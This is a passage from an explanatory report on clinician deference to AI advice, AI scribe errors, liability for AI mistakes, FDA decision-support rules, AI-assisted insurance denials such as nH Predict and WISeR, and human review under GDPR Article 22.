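These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the second group were unaltered. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered suggestions, its top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the three with wrong suggestions. Replacing an unaltered suggestion with a wrong one would then have lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the suggestions was probably larger.

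Even so, the physicians were right in most of the cases where the AI suggestion was deliberately wrong. Some had not looked at the suggestion, and others must have read and rejected it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that everyone in the trial had taken the AI course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Physicians without the course might have done worse, so it may still have helped. But the result shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to rely on by itself. Section 11 covers a follow-up trial of warnings.

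### What planted errors can and cannot show

Deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice helps separate deference from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. In the Lahore study, the doctors who saw the wrong suggestions were chosen at random, so the difference in scores must come from the suggestions or from chance, and the confidence intervals make chance an unlikely explanation.

But the study compared wrong advice with mostly good advice, and no group worked without AI. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion would still have scored lower than one helped by a correct suggestion. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than deference to wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they have training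 in AI. If so, the lack of good advice could account for a substantial part of the gap.

The trial also can't give a rate for ordinary practice, because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. The share of all cases in which a clinician gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one is

$$P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{clinician right} \mid \text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{clinician switches} \mid \text{both})$$

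Suppose that clinicians working alone would be right in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but that they abandon 40% of those correct answers to follow the AI. They make 12 such errors per 100 cases if the AI is wrong half the time, but 1.2 if it is wrong 5% of the time, even though they are just as likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

Doctors would probably also behave differently in real practice. People check less when a system is nearly always right, as section 1 described, so the last term could be higher in a hospital than in an experiment full of errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, but also has less reason to be careful because nobody will get hurt. ChatGPT-4o is well behind current models, which make fewer mistakes, though their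 remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used an AI's real errors rather than planted ones. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and most had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

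The estimate matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common method. If a pathologist puts a sample above 25% when it is really below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong drug.

Participants switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it in 67 of 560 estimates. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The 7% rate in section 1 is those 38 as a share of all 560 estimates. The rate would be higher if it counted only the right answers that the AI wrongly contradicted. If there were 100 of those, for example, it would be 38%.

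The AI improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But at the threshold that decides whether the test will work, these switches turned right answers wrong nine more times than they turned wrong answers right. Average error can therefore fall while the decisions that depend on the estimates get slightly worse, and a hospital that tracked only average error would not notice.

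These counts include some noise. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their answer after two weeks anyway. Someone who first said 24% might well have said 27% the next time.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. Participants' final estimates were about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's. A pathologist who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would finish at around 30%, past the threshold, without accepting the AI's figure. Participants moved less when the AI's advice was poor, but they still moved toward it. Going halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as you are, so anchoring is a problem mainly when people can't tell which estimates are bad.

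Participants worked against the countdown mentioned in section 1 for half of the images. With the countdown, their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied), but they gave up 19 right answers in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but the cases were so few and varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a working day, in which pressure comes from the samples still waiting.

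More experienced participants relied on the AI less. This protects them from its errors, but they also gain less when it is right.

### Does experience protect radiologists?

The best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), is more alarming. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had written its suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

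| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the very experienced ones chose the wrong category more than half the time. As in the Lahore study, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice, so the radiologists would have misread some of these mammograms anyway.

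The drop is much larger than the 7% in pathology mostly because the two figures have different denominators. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the 40 test cases, so the very experienced radiologists' fall of 37 points on those cases amounts to about 11% of all readings. For the inexperienced group, the figure is about 18%. Some of the remaining gap may be because the pathologists had already given their own answer two weeks earlier, whereas the radiologists read each image with the suggestion in front of them.

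Doctors may not trust AI advice more than human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. An AI may still do more damage than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

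### When the AI does not flag a cancer

The errors described so far are mostly commission errors. Omission errors are harder to study because there is no suggestion to accept or reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which ten readers from the English breast screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

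This comparison is better than those in Lahore and in the Dratsch experiment because it includes the same readers working without AI. It suggests that the readers treated an unmarked image as probably healthy and missed almost half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. But the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

A trial in real breast screening found an overall benefit from AI support. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

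More detections would be less impressive if the radiologists using AI had also missed more of the dangerous cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with AI.

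These results are consistent with each other. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI fails to mark ten of them. If the missing marks lower the readers' detection rate for those ten from 71% to 39%, the readers miss about three cancers they would have found without the AI. The AI still helps overall if its marks lead the readers to more than three extra cancers among the other 90 women. MASAI measured only the net result, so it can't show how many cancers readers missed because the AI hadn't marked them.

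### Do clinicians lose skill?

Human review is less useful if the reviewer can no longer do the task. The main evidence that reviewers lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen in real time.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of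 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* suggested other causes. Venet Osmani noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker pointed to major changes in the endoscopy department during the study.

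Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They found no drop in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period in which they used AI. The study counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory result.

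| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither their rate nor the experienced doctors' rate was significantly different from before. The after-AI rate for the inexperienced group is unreliable because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

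The two studies may not conflict. In Poland the doctors switched between days with and without AI, while in Norway the AI had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits, since a doctor who expects the software to mark growths may look less actively until it is clear that the software is no longer available. A temporary loss would still matter in a clinic where the AI is sometimes unavailable. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may account for most of the fall in Poland.

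In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals maintain the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. That is a reasonable goal, but somebody has to measure those skills to know whether a hospital is meeting it.

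Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to this and other letters. They also point out that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, trials comparing doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit, because the group without AI will do worse than doctors did before the technology arrived. A pooled analysis of 20 trials, which they cite, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection in every comparison group had fallen by the full 6 points, the real gain would be only about 2 points. This is a worst case, and many of the doctors in those trials may have used AI too briefly for it to apply.

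### When doctors reject better advice

Several studies suggest that doctors lose more accuracy by ignoring AI than by following it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians six complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others (adjusted difference 2 points, confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it could in principle have gained about 16 points by submitting its answers.

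It is unclear why they did not. The researchers suggest the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. Only the last two would be under-reliance, since a physician who asks a poor question may never see the right answer. Under-reliance seems to be a better explanation for the pathologists, because the AI's estimate was always on their screen and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept it when it contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right.

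Goh's result does not hold for every task. In a later trial of 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 did significantly better at deciding how to manage patients, such as which tests and treatments to choose, according to NEJM Clinician. This may be because a management plan has many parts, so a doctor can add a good idea from the AI without giving up their own, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means admitting that the first one was wrong.

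The gap between doctors and AI has since grown. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases after asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

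The very hard cases overstate the difference in everyday practice, because a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are stronger evidence. In 100 of them, a physician who always copied the system would have lost at most 20 correct diagnoses, with a net gain of 33. By the standard in section 1, deference would be justified in those cases, unless some easy check could catch the system's remaining errors.

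A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and somebody has to notice. Simulated cases don't test this because they already contain the answer to every question that turns out to matter.

An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together. In those cases, human oversight would make care worse. Goh's trial fits this argument. MASAI shows that doctors using AI can do better than doctors alone, but it did not test the AI alone. The argument also depends on the AI being better at the whole task. A model may be better than a doctor at diagnosing rare diseases, but the doctor may still be the only one who can notice that the model was given the wrong patient's file.

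### How often does it happen in real care?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, concludes that existing studies do not establish how often clinicians harm patients by following wrong AI advice, or how large or lasting that harm is. The best trials in real care, such as MASAI, count patients' outcomes to show whether clinicians do better overall with AI. In breast screening they do, but a better overall result can still include people whom the AI harmed.

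One trial with real patients tested for signs of deference to a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes that doctors wrote after consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. If doctors were adopting its assessments wholesale, the two sets of notes should have differed. A classification program could hardly distinguish the two sets, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

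This is encouraging, but it can only rule out copying common enough to change the notes as a group. The notes would look the same if doctors adopted one wrong statement in every 200 consultations, or if the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway.

The first term in the formula above, how often the AI is wrong, is easier to measure, and it can be high. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of hospital software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. With so many false alarms, staff probably learned to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. The missed cases would have caused harm through deference only if staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the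 patient didn't have sepsis, and the study did not measure that.

Legal claims and complaints (section 9) can't provide the missing rate either, because they include only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the AI. A patient whose cancer is diagnosed two years after a clear scan can't know that the software failed to mark it, or that the radiologist would have spotted it without the software.

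Hospitals could measure how often their clinicians follow wrong AI advice. For a random sample of patients, the software could withhold its output until the clinician had recorded a diagnosis. Later tests would show which diagnoses were right, and the hospital could count how often clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis after seeing the output and how often they corrected a wrong one. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians would be right in 60% of those, only three cases in 100 could lead a clinician to switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. A hospital would need more than 3,000 recorded diagnoses to observe 100 such cases. Having to record a diagnosis first might also make clinicians more careful than usual, so the rate among other patients could be higher.

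## Who answers for AI errors in patient records, treatment and insurance?

The clinician who signs a note or chooses a treatment is usually the first to answer for an AI error in it, often together with the hospital. Insurers answer for denials of coverage, though no court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth, one of the largest, let software make its denials. Patients have more trouble holding developers liable, because a developer can argue that a clinician had the final say.

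| Route | What the AI produces | Who signs | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A draft clinical note | The treating clinician | The clinician and the hospital |
| Treatment | A finding or recommendation | The treating clinician | The clinician, the hospital and, less often, the developer |
| Insurance | A predicted length of stay, or an assessment of a request | The insurer's or contractor's clinician | The insurer |

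### From speech to a signed note

An AI scribe works much like the police report software in section 5. It transcribes a consultation and drafts a note, with headings such as history, examination and plan, for the clinician to edit and sign. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that its cardiologist authors spent about 30% less time on documentation with such a tool and could look at the patient instead of the keyboard. They also caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described their cancer history. They consider clinicians fully responsible for whatever they sign.

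In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of transcripts produced by OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these invented passages were potentially harmful, such as references to violence. Invented passages were more common when speakers paused for longer. Newer models may do better, but a clinician still needs the recording to prove that a line in a transcript is false. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that one medical scribe tool built on Whisper deleted its recordings.

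### How often are the drafts wrong?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. One AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each of the more important ones. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share was 24.8% when invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, were excluded. Two clinicians each checked a small, separate sample of the errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12.

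Many of the errors could affect care. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note recorded an allergy to aspirin.

Other published rates look much lower, partly because they count sentences. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a note of 25 sentences would be

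$$1-(1-0.0147)^{25} \approx 31\%$$

Real errors probably cluster in the same notes, which would lower this figure. But a vendor could truthfully advertise that 98.5% of its sentences are free of hallucinations even if a large minority of its notes contain at least one.

The reviewer's standard matters even more. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample of the notes with more lenient instructions for accepting a proposed error, the share accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A buyer can therefore compare two scribes only if the same reviewers apply the same standard to both. The comparison should also include doctors' own notes. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues describe, 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations contained hallucinations.

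Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A clinician can see a false sentence and delete it, but has to remember the consultation to notice what is missing, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out. Automatic checks don't solve this yet. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox's team removed known facts from notes and asked AI models to find the gaps. One of the better methods flagged only 36.9% of those notes.

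All these rates are for drafts, and Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians would catch before signing. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* thought their scribe was safe only if someone reviewed every note. If clinicians fully corrected nine in ten faulty drafts, about 3% of signed notes would still contain an error.

### How a false entry spreads

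If the clinician signs the note with the false aspirin allergy, the error can spread like the penicillin allergy in section 1, and an emergency doctor may withhold aspirin from the patient during a heart attack. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, and Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that about half the text in notes at one US health system duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. Copies of the allergy would look like independent confirmations even though they all came from one inaudible answer.

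Omissions can spread in the same way. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a simulated patient's allergies as "nil known", although the patient was allergic to prawns. Insurers read clinical notes too, so a note that leaves out a failed treatment could lead a reviewer to refuse to cover the next one.

If the patient sues over the withheld aspirin, the clinician who signed the note is the obvious defendant. The emergency doctor could argue that it was reasonable to trust a signed record when there was no time to ask. As with the police reports in section 5, nobody can show whether the software or the person who signed introduced the error unless the hospital keeps the recording, the first draft and the edits.

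### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. US juries usually decide this after hearing experts from both sides, while German courts rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

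A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation can still be liable if a careful doctor would have rejected it. But if a doctor overrides a correct recommendation, it may be used against them in court. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer can find them.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Only the information about the AI varied.

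| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors can reasonably take the AI's detection as some evidence that the bleed was visible, but they see only one scan. Suppose an AI marks 100 scans and 90 of the marks are false alarms. A radiologist gets no credit for correctly rejecting those 90, because none of those patients has a reason to sue, but wrongly rejecting one of the other 10 can lead to a trial. Radiologists therefore have a legal incentive to accept marks they doubt, which would lead to more unnecessary scans and treatment.

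*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the image both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who had read it only once. This gives radiologists a legal reason to form their own view first.

Advice about treatment may work differently. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

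| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The second and third rows both describe a doctor who gave a non-standard dose. US adults and German doctors judged that decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, so the advice gave the doctor some protection. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting the advice and rejecting it received similar ratings. The test could rule out only a difference larger than half a standard deviation, so a smaller one may exist.

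The differences are all below one point, and the studies measured ratings, not verdicts. Participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. The results still cast doubt on an older worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI. At least in the US, the law may instead encourage doctors to defer to AI.

### The FDA's test of independent review

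The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless the software meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software's advice.

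FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The non-binding guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Mammography AI remains a device no matter how well developers explain it, because it analyses images.

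Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the FDA previously placed this limit under the third condition and has never defined "time-critical". The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper. Newer evidence is less clear, since the pathologists in section 8 abandoned no more correct answers with a countdown than without one. The limit still makes sense, because a doctor with no time to check the output can't catch an error in it.

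Another change makes it easier for doctors to defer to software. According to Hooper Lundy, another law firm, software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. The FDA will now not enforce its device rules if the software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The doctor should check whether the recommended option is the only appropriate one, but can accept it without making the choice that a list would require.

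The FDA's test concerns what the software is designed to allow, so a product can pass even if doctors never read its explanations. Developers could record how often doctors open the explanations and how often they reject a wrong recommendation.

### How contracts divide the cost

A patient can sue a hospital for its employees' negligence, and possibly for its own if, for instance, it kept using a tool it knew was faulty. To win a case against the developer, the patient generally has to show that the product was defective or the developer was careless. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of UK and Irish law, found that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's error, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility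 with the manufacturer.

The contract between hospital and developer can matter more than the law in deciding who pays for an AI error. It may cap what the developer pays, disclaim any promise of accuracy, or require the hospital to cover claims against the developer. If a patient wins $2 million from a hospital because of an AI error, and the contract caps the developer's share at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $1.8 million. Because the patient never signed the contract, they can still sue the developer, but the developer may then be able to recover the money from the hospital.

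Some contracts also require a clinician to review every output. If the hospital gives clinicians no time to do this, the clause mainly protects the developer. Mello and Guha (2024), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, advise hospitals to bargain for better terms before they buy. Most of these contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how often hospitals succeed.

### From a predicted stay to a denial

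Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Many members choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs. If a member needs several weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay, the insurer decides how long to pay for it.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to predict how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. Former patients and their families are suing, alleging that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers gave staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours.

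Even an accurate prediction of a patient's stay can be a bad limit on insurance coverage. If the median stay for similar patients is 20 days, half of them need longer, and stopping payment on day 20 would be wrong for many of those patients. It would also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because patients who can't pay for themselves would leave around day 20.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) sets out what is in dispute.

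| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| naviHealth has used nH Predict for nursing facility stays since July 2019 | Not disputed |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | Finding of a Senate investigation in 2024, cited by the court |
| nH Predict replaced doctors in coverage decisions | Alleged, and denied by UnitedHealth |
| UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members | Not yet decided |

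The higher denial rate does not show that the tool caused the denials or that they were wrong. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services company, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the company's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Members whose plans don't promise that people will decide might therefore have no claim of this kind.

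In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its staff. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that members overpaid for their insurance.

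### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win at least 180, and nobody would review the other 99,800.

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a strong case, and they may win with documents that the first reviewer never saw. Both would make the share of appealed denials that are reversed higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so the low number of appeals doesn't show that the remaining denials were right.

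To estimate the error rate, independent doctors have to review a random sample of all denials. The US health department's inspector general did this for large Medicare Advantage insurers and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample dates from 2019 and did not single out denials involving AI, but the result shows how far apart the two rates can be.

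### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before a procedure. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required it in six states for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine. Technology companies use AI to help handle the requests and receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

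Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The second safeguard is weak if few patients appeal, since the company then keeps its payment for most wrong denials.

Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment went badly in its early months. In February, Medicare's administrators told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. They also questioned the Washington contractor's "denial patterns". In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*,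 writes that records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit include reports of harm to patients. The administrators' letters to contractors do not show whether anyone lost care they needed.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger. Some of the care avoided may have been the waste the programme was meant to prevent, but the study does not show how many of the patients who went without a procedure needed it. It also does not show how much of the fall was due to the AI, because any approval requirement discourages some requests.

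WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a bill containing a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop WISeR.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states now require a person to make or review insurance denials. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool's output must be based on the patient's own circumstances, not just data about groups. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona's law took effect in July 2026 and requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually.

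These laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans and for employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly. The members suing UnitedHealth therefore depend on federal rules, which require a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. In 2024, Medicare's administrators added that a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending care after a hospital stay. The state laws don't cover traditional Medicare either, so they don't protect WISeR patients in Arizona and Texas, two of the pilot's six states.

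## Does a human signature make an automated decision a human one?

A signature alone usually doesn't make an automated decision a human one, but some of the main laws on automated decisions may not apply if a person properly considers the case. Those laws often apply only when no person takes part. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who scores below 50, and the employer pays someone to click "confirm" on each rejection, ten times a minute. The applicants are no better off, but the employer can argue that a person rejected them and that the law doesn't apply. Some courts and lawmakers have responded by asking how much the software's output influenced the decision. Others have set out what a reviewer must do for the review to count as human involvement.

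### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

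The word "solely" creates a loophole, which European data protection authorities tried to narrow in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, a token review doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions, an argument similar to Workday's (see section 7).

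In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges rejected this argument in three steps:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected the woman, because a German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

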